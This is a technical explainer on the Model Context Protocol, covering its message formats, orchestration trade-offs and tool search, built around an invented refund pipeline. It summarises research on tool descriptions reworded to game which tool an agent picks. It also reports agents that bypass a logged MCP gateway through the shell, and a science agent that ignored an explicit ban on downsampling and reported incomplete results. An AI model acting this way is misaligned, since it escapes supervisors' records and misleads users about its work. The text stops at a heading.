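# The Model Context Protocol in agent orchestration: tool discovery, decoupling and human supervision

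## What the protocol does and how an orchestrated system is built

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software such as databases, mail systems and payment services. An application that follows the standard can get a list of the operations any conforming program offers and call them, without custom code for each program. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published MCP in November 2024, and a fund under the Linux Foundation took it over in December 2025. The current version is dated 2026-07-28. It no longer has the opening handshake and sessions that older tutorials often describe.

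Developers use MCP to build agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A system with several tools or several agents needs orchestration, which means deciding which of them does what, in which order and with which information.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of functions. Instead of answering, the model can then output a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names one function and supplies its arguments. The application around the model reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. OpenAI introduced the technique to developers on 13 June 2023 as "function calling", according to the timeline in AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol*.

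An agent repeats this in a loop:

1. The application puts the user's request and the definitions of the available tools into the context window, which is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens (word fragments), that the model can take in at once.
2. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call.
3. If the output is a tool call, the application runs the tool and appends the result, or an error message, to the conversation.
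4. The model reads the longer conversation and outputs its next step.

In an ordinary program, a developer fixes the order of steps beforehand. In an agent system, the model chooses each step based on the results so far, so the agent can handle unforeseen cases but can also take unwanted steps.

Function calling connects the model to the application but does not specify how the application reaches the software behind each function. MCP standardises that connection. The application extracts tool definitions and results from MCP messages and passes them to the model, so the model never has to read the messages themselves.

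### An invented example: refunds in an online shop

An imaginary shop wants an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp for 84 euros, order A-1042, never arrived. The agent has to find the order, check what the carrier reports, perhaps file a claim for the lost parcel, refund the customer and answer the message. The agent depends on four outside parts.

| Part | Who runs it | What it does |
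|---|---|---|
| Order server | The shop | Looks up orders and delivery status; supplies the refund policy |
| Mail server | The shop | Fetches customers' messages and sends replies |
| Payment server | A payment company | Returns money to a customer's card |
| Shipping-claims agent | The carrier | Investigates lost parcels, often for days, and decides whether the carrier pays |

In this pipeline, looking up the same order twice does no harm, but paying the same refund twice loses 84 euros. The mail server brings text from strangers into the same context window as the model's instructions. The claims agent belongs to another company, and the shop can see its answers but not how it produces them.

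### Hosts, clients, servers and gateways

The architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes three software roles in MCP. The host is the application that runs the model, holds the conversation and interacts with the user. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are hosts, and so is the shop's refund application in the example. A server is a program that offers tools or data through the protocol. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. The refund application connects to the order, mail and payment servers, so it contains three clients.

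The term "server" refers to a program's role, wherever it runs. A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages through standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives every program. A remote server receives messages over HTTP, as a website does, and typically serves many clients.

The division also limits the information each server receives. The design principles on the architecture page of the Model Context Protocol specification state that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls what passes between servers. In the refund pipeline, the payment server should receive a payment reference and an amount, but not the customer's letter. However, if the model copies a sentence from the letter into an argument of the payment tool, the client will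 send it to the server unless the host checks for this.

Larger installations often add a gateway, a service between clients and servers that routes calls, applies rules and keeps records. A gateway acts as a server to the clients and as a client to the servers, so it does not add a fourth role to the protocol. In the current version, every HTTP request must repeat its method and tool name in the headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A gateway can therefore route a call without parsing the message body (Model Context Protocol release announcement, 2026).

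Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions, such as one that looks up an order. Resources are data for the model to read, such as the shop's refund policy. Prompts are reusable templates for instructions, such as one that a member of staff selects to review a disputed refund. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* describes tools as "model-controlled", because the model can find and invoke them by itself. Normally, the application loads resources and the user picks prompts. Agents depend mostly on tools, and most of the difficulties in orchestration come from them.

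### Listing tools and calling one

Before the agent can look up an order, the host has to learn what the order server offers. Its client sends a `tools/list` request, here in the 2026-07-28 format:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 11,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
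      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "refund-desk", "version": "3.1" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field identifies the message format, JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for one program to ask another to run a function. The client picks the `id`, and the server repeats it in the response so that the client can match the response to its request. A client may not reuse an `id` while the first request is still open. The `method` field names the operation, and `params` holds its inputs. Listing tools needs no inputs beyond the `_meta` block, although a client can add a cursor to fetch a long list page by page.

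The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to include two fields in `_meta`, the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A server must reject a request that lacks either one. The fields are repeated because the protocol has no sessions, so a server cannot rely on anything from an earlier message. The capability in this request, `elicitation`, means that the client can ask the user a question on a server's behalf. The third field, `clientInfo`, gives the client's name and version. Clients should normally send it, but the protocol does not verify it, so it should be used for logging and not for deciding which clients to trust.

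The order server responds:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 11,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "get_order",
        "title": "Look up an order",
        "description": "Returns items, price and delivery status. Use before any refund.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "For example A-1042" }
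          },
          "required": ["order_id"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

A `resultType` of `complete` means that the server has finished. The other value in the core protocol, `input_required`, means that the server needs something more before it can finish, such as a person's confirmation. Each entry under `tools` defines one tool. Its `name` identifies the tool in later calls, and its `title` is a label for people. The `description` explains to the model what the tool does and when to use it. The `inputSchema` specifies the arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. This tool takes one required piece of text, `order_id`. `ttlMs` is the server's suggestion for how long the client may keep the list, here 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), and `cacheScope` determines who may reuse it.

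The host combines the tool lists from all its clients into one registry and shows the definitions to the model. Whoever writes a tool's description therefore adds text to the model's context window, and the wording can affect which tool the agent picks. Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so if two servers both offer `search`, the host needs some way to tell the tools apart, such as a prefix.

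Suppose that the model reads the customer's complaint and outputs a call to `get_order`. The host finds the client that serves this tool, and the client sends:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
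      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "refund-desk", "version": "3.1" }
    }
  }
}
```

Only `name` and `arguments` are new. The name must match the listed one exactly, and the arguments must fit the input schema. The server looks up the order and returns:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
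    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "A-1042: one lamp, 84.00 EUR. Carrier reports the parcel lost." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

`content` is a list because one result can combine text, images, audio and links to resources. A server can also return the same information as structured data in `structuredContent`, which ordinary code can check against an output schema if the tool definition includes one. The host appends the result to the conversation, and the loop repeats.

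The server reports failures to the client in two ways. If the client asks for a tool that does not exist or sends a malformed message, the server returns an `error` with a numeric code instead of a `result`, and a model can seldom fix that. If the request was valid but the tool could not do its job, for example because the shop has no order A-1024, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in `content`. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass these explanations to the model, which can then correct the order number and try again.

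### What the protocol leaves to the host

These messages do not determine which tool is used next. According to its guide, the Model Context Protocol "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" (large language models) or how they manage the information that servers supply. The protocol deliberately leaves the complicated work of orchestration to the host, because its design principles call for servers that are very easy to build.

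The shop's developers still have to decide whether one agent handles the whole case or one reads the mail and another has access to the payment tool, how much of a long exchange stays in the context window, and when an agent should give up after repeated errors. They also have to enforce the order of steps. The description of `get_order` advises using it before any refund, but a model can overlook that advice. If the rule matters, they have to enforce it in code, either in the host or in the payment server.

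The host is also responsible for the user interface. The specification says a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call, which in standards language is a recommendation, not a requirement. The decision to require approval can look minor in practice. In OpenAI's developer documentation, it is one setting, `require_approval`, next to the server's address. The example sets it to "never" for a server that only reads public documentation, and the text advises developers to use approvals when they share sensitive data.

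For the refund application, supporting MCP means only that it can reach the payment server and understand its responses. The model, the host's code and the payment server's own checks determine whether the right customer gets 84 euros exactly once.

### Origin and adoption

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. The company's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, recalled in an Agentic AI Foundation press release (2025) that it started as a fix for a problem Anthropic's own teams had. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains the problem, which was that every new data source needed its own connector. The first release, on 25 November 2024, included software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries that handle the protocol's messages for programmers, and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

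The specification of the Model Context Protocol cites the Language Server Protocol as an inspiration. Code editors need help specific to each programming language, such as completing a half-typed name or marking an error. The Language Server Protocol, which Microsoft, Red Hat and Codenvy announced in June 2016, lets one helper program per language serve many editors.

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google have also backed MCP, which makes it more useful as a standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support in March 2025, beginning with the company's kit for building agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* reports that the company then added support for remote MCP servers to its main API and joined MCP's steering committee. Soon after Altman's announcement,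 Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, promised support in the Gemini models. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quotes him calling MCP "a good protocol".

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* said that the governance model would stay the same, with the project's maintainers in charge. Other companies also shape the protocol. In *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates*, Google's engineers say that they led the push to remove sessions and co-founded the working group on the subject with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

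When Anthropic gave the protocol away, it counted more than 97 million SDK downloads a month for Python and TypeScript. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 release announcement reported close to half a billion a month across the project's top tier of kits, which also includes Go and C#. The two counts cover different sets of kits, so they do not give an exact growth rate, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) estimates a fourfold rise during the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use something, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Anthropic's directory of connectors for Claude is a smaller but more informative sample, because somebody had to build each entry. It grew from over 75 connectors in December 2025 to over 950 in July 2026.

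## Deciding whether to put a shared protocol between agents and tools

The usual argument for MCP is that it reduces the number of connectors developers need. Suppose that the online shop grows into a company with 4 agent applications, for refunds, purchasing, marketing and staff questions, and 12 systems that these applications might use. If developers write a separate connector for every pairing, they need up to 4 × 12 = 48. If every application contains an MCP client and every system has an MCP server, they need 4 + 12 = 16 protocol implementations. For N applications and M systems, that is up to N × M connectors against N + M implementations, so the saving grows with both numbers. There is no saving with two applications and two systems, which need four pieces of code either way, or with one application and 12 systems, which need 12 connectors or 13 protocol implementations.

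The 48 connectors are an upper limit, because they include some that nobody would have built, such as one for the marketing application to issue refunds. If each application needs 3 systems and no two applications share any, the company needs 12 connectors without the protocol, fewer than the 16 implementations it needs with the protocol. If all four applications need the same 3 systems, it still needs 12 connectors without the protocol, but only 7 implementations with it. The saving depends more on how many applications share a system than on how many systems there are.

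The application's piece is also smaller than the system's, because a development kit handles most of the protocol. For the system's piece, somebody still has to write the code that talks to the payment company's software, as they would for a connector. The shop saves that work if the payment company publishes and maintains the server. If the shop has to write the server itself and only the refund application uses it, the shop does the work of writing a connector and also has a server to run.

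### Who writes the server, and what it contains

Most companies whose software an agent might use already publish an API, an interface through which other programs can read and change their data. The common style is REST, in which a program sends ordinary web requests, such as one to fetch an order and another to delete it. In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) took 116 MCP servers from the official catalogue of July 2025 and traced each tool through the code to the service behind it. Of the 114 servers they could analyse, 88.6% relied wholly or partly on the vendor's REST API. That share is probably too high for servers in general, since the researchers included only vendors with a public REST API. Of the 87 servers that relied on REST entirely, 80 only passed requests on and returned the responses, apart from routine tasks such as logging in and handling errors.

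So a typical server is a thin layer, and it also exposes only a small part of the API. Mastouri and colleagues could match the tools of 42 servers against a machine-readable description of the whole API. The median server exposed 19% of the API's operations. The median was 68% for APIs with up to 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. The developers had left out 93% of the operations that delete something and 81% of those that only read. A company that replaces its own connector with the vendor's server may find that an operation it needs is missing.

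A program can generate an MCP server from an API's description. Mastouri and colleagues built one, ran it on 77 APIs and tested 2,190 of the resulting tools, of which 76% worked. The failures came in clusters. A wrong or missing entry about how to log in disabled every sampled tool for GitHub and for the payments company Stripe. After the descriptions were repaired automatically, 94.2% of the tools worked, including all 151 from Stripe. A researcher chose the tool and supplied valid inputs in these trials, so they tested whether calls go through, but not whether an agent would pick the right tool from the hundreds that a large API yields.

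*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the claim that conversion takes "minimal effort". The claim fits that paper's project, a small content management system with a REST API that the team had written itself. The team put MCP tools over the existing API, and a chat assistant could then do what users did through the web pages. The claim is too optimistic for the 18 of 77 APIs in which at least one generated tool failed.

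### What the protocol decouples

Once a server exists, its developers and the host's developers can make several decisions separately:

- The shop can change the company that supplies its model, because the host translates MCP's tool definitions into whatever format the new model expects.
- The payment company can write its server in Go while the shop writes its application in Python.
- Either side can move its software to other machines, as long as the client can still reach the server.
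- The payment company can fix a fault or add a tool without waiting for the shop to release a new version.

A call can fit the input schema and still be misinterpreted. If the payment server expects an amount in cents and the model supplies 84 for a refund of 84 euros, the server accepts the number and the customer receives 84 cents. The schema also does not contain the shop's business rules, such as refusing a refund when the carrier has already compensated the customer. A correctly formed response does not show that the server's operator can be trusted with customers' data.

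*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind of decoupling on research computers. The researchers wrote thin MCP servers over services that scientists already used, without changing the services themselves. Several of these services came from Globus, a platform for moving data and running code at different computing centres. The researchers then gave four tasks to Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4.

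In one task the agent worked across two American supercomputing centres. It had to check that both machines were online, download protein sequences and align them at the first centre, copy the result to the second, and build evolutionary trees with three programs. It wrote the Python code joining these steps, which researchers would otherwise write by hand. In another task it calculated an electronic property of six battery solvents, and the values agreed with the published literature.

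The protocol still left users to supply many details in the prompt. For the evolutionary trees, the prompt listed the identifiers of each centre's services and the installed programs, and gave a rule for rewriting file paths when data left the first centre. People had previously kept this knowledge in their scripts.

The agent also did not always do what the prompt asked. The researchers named ten species for the trees, but the agent's final summary listed six. For a report on file storage, they asked for up to 10,000 events and forbade downsampling, but the agent drew its chart from a sample of 87. Pan and colleagues themselves report incomplete tasks and repeated mistakes, as well as cases where the agent read an error message and corrected its own call. Handling access tokens for login on hosted servers was also so complicated that they ran the servers in the user's own environment instead.

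The study used one host and one model, and had no comparison group working with ordinary scripts or direct API calls. It showed that the arrangement can work, but it is hard to tell how much MCP contributed, because one of the tools ran any Python function the agent wrote, and an agent with a terminal could have done much the same.

### How a reworded description changes behaviour

The agent's choice of tool depends on wording that the server's owner can change at any time. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* by giving models a request and two tools that differed only in their descriptions. They ran every case in both orders because models favour whichever tool comes first. When the descriptions were identical, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

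They then added one sentence to one of the descriptions, saying that the tool was the most effective one for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 used the reworded tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Several edits together raised the ratio above eleven to one. Even a claim that the tool was "actively maintained" produced a ratio of more than four to one. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and such wording may have less effect on newer ones. The two tools also did the same job, so the experiment does not show whether new wording makes an agent call a tool when it would otherwise have called none.

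Careless wording in tool descriptions affects which tools agents select, as promotional wording does. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a survey of 10,831 MCP servers, reports thousands with descriptions that explain inputs wrongly or omit what the tools return. In a controlled test, faults in explaining what a tool does had the largest effect on selection (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

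Suppose the payment company in the refund pipeline changes a tool's description from "Refunds a payment" to "Resolves complaints about an order by refunding the payment". The tool's name, inputs and code stay the same, so every automated check of the interface passes. But an agent that used to file a claim with the carrier first might now refund at once. If the payment server suggests the same five-minute cache time as the order server, the new text can reach the model within minutes, without any release by the shop. Separate release schedules are therefore risky when descriptions change, even though they help with bug fixes. The shop can reduce the risk by storing a copy of each definition it has tested and rerunning its test cases before it accepts a changed one.

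Switching to another company's model calls for new tests too. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested six models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Each model had the same possible actions in two forms, as MCP-style tools and as typed commands, and the same code carried them out. Commands scored higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and tools in 8. Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with tools and 56.7 with commands on the household tasks, but 64.4 with tools and 59.5 with commands on the shopping tasks. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the best scorer in two of the three environments, had scores with tools and commands that never differed by more than four points.

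Shi and colleagues also found that behaviour diverged in 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs, but that figure is harder to interpret because two runs over the same interface can also diverge. The differences in score alone show that a set of tools that suits one model may not suit its replacement.

### Direct calls, command-line tools and MCP compared

A common alternative to MCP is to write the API calls into the application and offer them to the model as functions. Another is to give the model a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and let it use existing command-line tools such as GitHub's `gh`.

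| | Direct API calls | Command-line tools | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | One connector for each pairing of application and system | Low where a good program exists, plus a secured machine to run it on | Low if the vendor runs the server; otherwise a connector and a server |
| Portability | Other applications need their own code or a shared library | Works for any agent with a shell and the right programs | Works for any host that supports MCP |
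| Control | The application's developer chooses each operation and its limits | The agent can do whatever the program and its login permit | The server's developer chooses the operations |
| What a supervisor sees | Whatever the developer decides to log and display | A line of text, which may combine several programs | A tool name and labelled arguments, in one format for all servers |

*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares the last two options on 14 criteria and finds a similar split. The command line does better on set-up, speed and cost, and MCP does better on security, governance and scale. The main difference is that a command-line tool gives the agent access to all its functions by default, while an MCP server exposes only the operations that its developers declared.

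Direct calls give developers the most control over a single application. The shop's developers could write a refund function that takes only an order number, looks up the price itself and rejects a second refund. They could also offer this function through their own MCP server, but a server from the payment company will not include the shop's rules.

MCP gives supervisors an advantage only if the agent has no other way to act. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) attached GitHub's MCP server to coding agents in 21 runs. In six runs the agent used only the MCP tools, and in another six it finished the task through the shell without calling any MCP tool. In four runs the agent sent requests straight to GitHub's web API. Telling the agents in the prompt which interface to use made little difference. Removing the shell's GitHub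 login worked much better, although two later runs still called no MCP tool. A gateway that records every MCP call would not have recorded the work done by other routes.

### The case for plain APIs and the command line

Mario Zechner (2025), a programmer who works with coding agents, argues that many MCP servers could have been command-line calls. His example is GitHub's server, which repeats functions of GitHub's command-line tool. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, made a similar case to the podcaster Lex Fridman in February 2026, according to Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI*. He argued in part that models have been trained on decades of manuals, tutorials and questions about shell commands, but on far less text about tool definitions. Tool definitions also take up room in the context window.

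A large experiment by researchers at the business software company ServiceNow supports the critics. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on 729 office tasks across three business platforms. One kind used publicly available MCP servers, and the other called the platforms' APIs directly from a terminal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the MCP agent completed 32.9% of the tasks and the terminal agent 72.7%, at about the same cost (51 and 56 cents a task). With three other models, MCP agents completed 37 to 39% and terminal agents 74 to 79%.

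The MCP agents failed mostly because they lacked the right tool. Asked to order an iPad, one agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket and failed the task. The server for the ServiceNow platform had 83 specialised tools, and the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 11.5% of the tasks there. On ERPNext, a platform for running a business, the same agent had 7 general tools that could create, read, change or delete any kind of record, and it completed 55.6%. Bechard and colleagues attribute the failures to the selection of tools and not the protocol, which is plausible given the narrow coverage that Mastouri and colleagues measured. The experiment is a good reason to check a ready-made server against the actual tasks before adopting it, but a weaker reason to avoid MCP, since an MCP server can also offer general tools.

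The complaint that MCP uses too many tokens has less support. One widely repeated estimate is that it uses 35 times as many as the command line. Alier Forment and colleagues compared the two on a six-step GitHub task, using seven hosts (which they call scaffoldings) and five models, and inspected the repository after each run to see whether the task had been completed. In the 13 cases where the same host and model completed the task with both interfaces, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical set-up typically changed the count by a factor of 1.5, so most of these ratios could be chance. Each interface failed in 3 of 19 runs.

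The host mattered more than the protocol. Two minimal hosts without MCP support completed all eight of their runs. The other five hosts used roughly 5 to 28 times as many tokens, even with no MCP server attached. The test covered only one task, on a service with an excellent command-line tool, so the result may not hold for services without one. But a team that wants to cut costs should probably look at its host before the protocol.

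Defenders of MCP reply that the command line's breadth also makes it dangerous. Addy Osmani's *Lesson 16* compares MCP to a power strip, which a laptop at home doesn't need but an office with 50 devices does, for surge protection and separate switches. A terminal agent with the shop's payment login could refund every order in the database. An MCP agent that lacks delete operations fails some tasks, but it also can't delete the wrong thing.

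The critics' answer is to give the terminal agent a restricted login. That works when the vendor's permissions are fine-grained enough. A login that allows refunds but cannot limit them to one per order still lets the agent refund the same order twice, and so does an MCP server with an equally permissive refund tool.

### When each choice is reasonable

Direct API calls suit a single application that needs a few known operations under strict rules. The refund application's access to the shop's order database is an example. The same team maintains both sides, no other application needs the connection yet, and a protocol would add a server without removing any work.

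Command-line tools suit varied work on a machine where mistakes are easy to undo, provided that a mature program exists and the agent's login has limited permissions. For example, they suit a coding agent that works on its own branch of a repository, but not an agent with access to customers' money, unless the payment system itself enforces limits on what the agent can do.

MCP is a reasonable choice when several applications share the same systems, or when a vendor maintains a server that covers the required tasks. It also suits products whose users connect services the developers cannot foresee. Alier Forment and colleagues, whose results favour small custom agents for fixed jobs, accept that a standard catalogue is worth the overhead in that case. Supervising agents across many systems is another good reason to use MCP, if the company can close the other routes by which an agent might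 act.

A team that is unsure can start with direct calls and keep them in a separate library. Most MCP servers are thin layers over an API, so if a second application later needs the same system, adding a server then should take little more work than adding it now.

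## Helping an agent find the right tool

A host connected to a handful of servers can put every tool definition into the context window. When there are hundreds of tools, it has to leave most definitions out and let the model search for the ones it needs.

### Fetching the list and keeping it fresh

A server with many tools can split its response to `tools/list` into pages. Suppose the payment company's server offers 120 tools and sends 50 at a time. The first response includes `nextCursor`, a piece of text that marks where the next page begins. The client repeats the request with that text as its `cursor` and continues until a response has no `nextCursor`. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) lets the server choose the page size and forbids clients to interpret or alter a cursor. An empty string is a valid cursor, so a client that treats it as the end of the list will miss the remaining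 tools.

Servers should also return their tools in the same order every time. With prompt caching, model providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next request starts with the same text. Tool definitions usually come near the start, so if two tools swap places, the provider may have to process everything from that point on again at full price.

McCaffrey (2026) proposed the `ttlMs` and `cacheScope` fields in the order server's response, and the current version requires them. If the order server sends its list at 12:00 with a five-minute lifetime, the client can reuse it until 12:05. After that, the client should fetch a new list the next time it needs one. A change notice overrides this lifetime, so if the server announces at 12:02 that its tools have changed, the client should treat its copy as out of date at once. But only clients that have opened a subscription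 stream receive these notices, and not every server sends them.

The lifetime of a tool list is only a hint, so a server may change its tools before the lifetime expires. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a client to fetch the list again early if a call fails unexpectedly, for instance because the tool no longer exists. Each page of the list also has its own lifetime. If the tools change while a client is collecting pages, the combined list can have gaps or duplicates, so a client that needs a consistent list should start again from the first page.

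If `cacheScope` is `public`, a shared gateway can give one user's cached tool list to another, which is fine if everybody gets the same tools. A server that filters its list by the caller's permissions needs `private`, or the gateway could show a trainee the tools meant for a manager. `cacheScope` does not stop anyone from calling a tool, so the server still has to check permissions.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python kit sets the lifetime to zero and the scope to `private` unless the server's developers choose otherwise. These defaults are safe, but clients then fetch the list again every time they need it.

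If a host uses prefixes to tell apart tools with the same name, it should choose the prefixes itself. The Model Context Protocol advises against using a server's self-reported name as the prefix, because two servers can report the same name, such as `payments`.

### When the full list becomes too long

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* described a typical set-up with five servers, whose 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. GitHub's 35 tools accounted for 26,000 of these and Slack's 11 tools for 21,000, so the number of tools is a poor guide to the space they need. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger catalogue, that of their employer Arcade, which runs tool calls for other companies' agents. The definitions of its roughly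 8,200 tools total 1.76 million tokens, more than any model they tested could take in.

The host resends the tool definitions at every step of the agent loop. Prompt caching makes this cheaper, but the definitions still fill the context window and the model still has to choose among them.

Long lists also made older models choose worse. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 500 requests, each with one correct tool placed among others sampled from a large collection. The models picked the correct tool in about 98% of cases with 10 tools and about 88% with 100. The researchers tested one of the three, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on longer lists, and it picked correctly in 87.4% of cases with 500 tools and 65% with 2,000.

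These figures probably overstate the problem for a current system. All three models are old, and a language model wrote the requests. The test also counted only one tool as correct, although a collection of 2,800 tools probably contains several that do the same job.

### Writing a definition that search can find

Search programs and models both depend on how a tool's definition is worded. Pan and colleagues measured how much text a search needs, using Rhea, their server for bioinformatics tools. A language model turned training tutorials into 380 requests, each with one correct tool. Search did worst with only the tools' names, improved when the researchers added descriptions, and improved further when they added longer documentation and the README files that accompany the tools' code. The requests came from tutorials about the same tools, so they may match the documentation's vocabulary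 better than ordinary users' requests would.

A good definition names the task in words that somebody would use to ask for it. Anthropic's example of a bad one is a tool called `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query". The improved version is called `search_customer_orders`, and its description lists what the tool can search by (date range, status or total amount) and what it returns. In the refund pipeline, the payment server could define its main tool like this:

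```json
{
  "name": "refund_card_payment",
  "description": "Returns money to the card a customer paid with, in full or in part. Use when an order was lost, damaged or sent back.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "From find_payment, for example pay_7731"
      },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
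        "description": "In euro cents: 8400 for 84.00 EUR"
      }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

The description of `payment_id` names the tool that supplies it, so an agent that has found only this tool can search for the other one next. The example for `amount_cents` makes the model less likely to enter euros instead of cents. In Anthropic's internal tests, sample calls raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. Claude's API has a separate field for sample calls, but MCP definitions don't, so server developers have to put them in the descriptions.

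The definition above leaves out a warning that the tool does not file claims with the carrier. The warning could help a model comparing two definitions, but it could mislead a keyword search, which would count "file" and "claims" as matches and ignore the "not". *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports a similar mistake at the payments company PayPal. A request to schedule a meeting and send invitations brought up `respond_to_meeting` ahead of `create_event` because the description of `respond_to_meeting` mentioned scheduling.

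A server's description matters too. In OpenAI's tool search, the model at first sees only each server's name and description, and loads that server's tools when it needs them. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends keeping the server description clear and short and putting the detail in the individual tools. It also advises keeping each group to fewer than ten functions when developers group functions themselves.

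### How PayPal searches more than 2,000 tools

Saha and colleagues built a search system called SCOUT into PayPal's gateway, which connects agents to more than 2,000 tools. It works in five steps:

1. The client asks the gateway for its tools and receives only two definitions, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`.
2. The model calls `tool_search` and describes the task in ordinary words.
3. The gateway searches its index of tools in two ways, by keyword and by meaning, and by default takes the best 15 results from each.
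4. It merges the two rankings and returns the full definitions of the top five tools. The model can ask for any number from 1 to 20.
5. The model calls `execute_tool` with the exact name of one of these tools and its arguments, and the gateway forwards the call to the right server.

The keyword search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well for exact names such as `create_pull_request`. For the search by meaning, a model converts every definition and query into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. One test query was a request to send a Slack message, but PayPal uses Microsoft Teams and no definition contains the word "Slack". The keyword search found nothing, while the search by meaning found `teams_send_message`.

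The two methods score tools on different scales, so the gateway cannot simply add their scores. It uses reciprocal rank fusion, which looks only at a tool's position in each ranking:

score = sum over both rankings of 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose that two refund tools come up for the same query:

| Tool | Keyword rank | Meaning rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_card_payment` | 1 | 4 | 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.03202 |
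| `refund_order` | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226 |

The second tool ranks higher, although the first came top in one of the rankings. Without the 60, the scores would be 1.25 and 1, and the first tool would rank higher. The constant shrinks the gaps between neighbouring ranks, so a good position in both rankings counts for more than first place in one. With 15 results from each search, a tool that comes last in both scores 0.0267, while a tool that comes first in one and is missing from the other scores 0.0164. Any tool that both searches find therefore ranks above every tool that only one finds.

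SCOUT cut the definitions at the start of a conversation from 140,200 tokens to about 1,300. Each search then adds about 2,500 tokens for five definitions, which lowers the saving from the 99% that Saha and colleagues report to 97% after one search and 94% after three. At about 500 tokens per definition, all 2,000 definitions in the catalogue would take about a million tokens, so the 140,200 tokens probably cover only part of it.

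Saha and colleagues measured the accuracy of the search but not whether agents complete more tasks. They ran 49 queries and left out four for which PayPal had no suitable tool. They report that a suitable tool came first for 84.8% of the rest and was among the top five for 95.6%. The first figure must be a mistake, because it is higher than the scores for both parts of the test (84.6% and 75.6%). Weighting the two parts by their size gives about 78%. Some of the tools counted as suitable were only the nearest match in the catalogue. The slowest 5% of searches took at least 936 milliseconds, although the design target was under 500.

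### Why the model calls found tools through `execute_tool`

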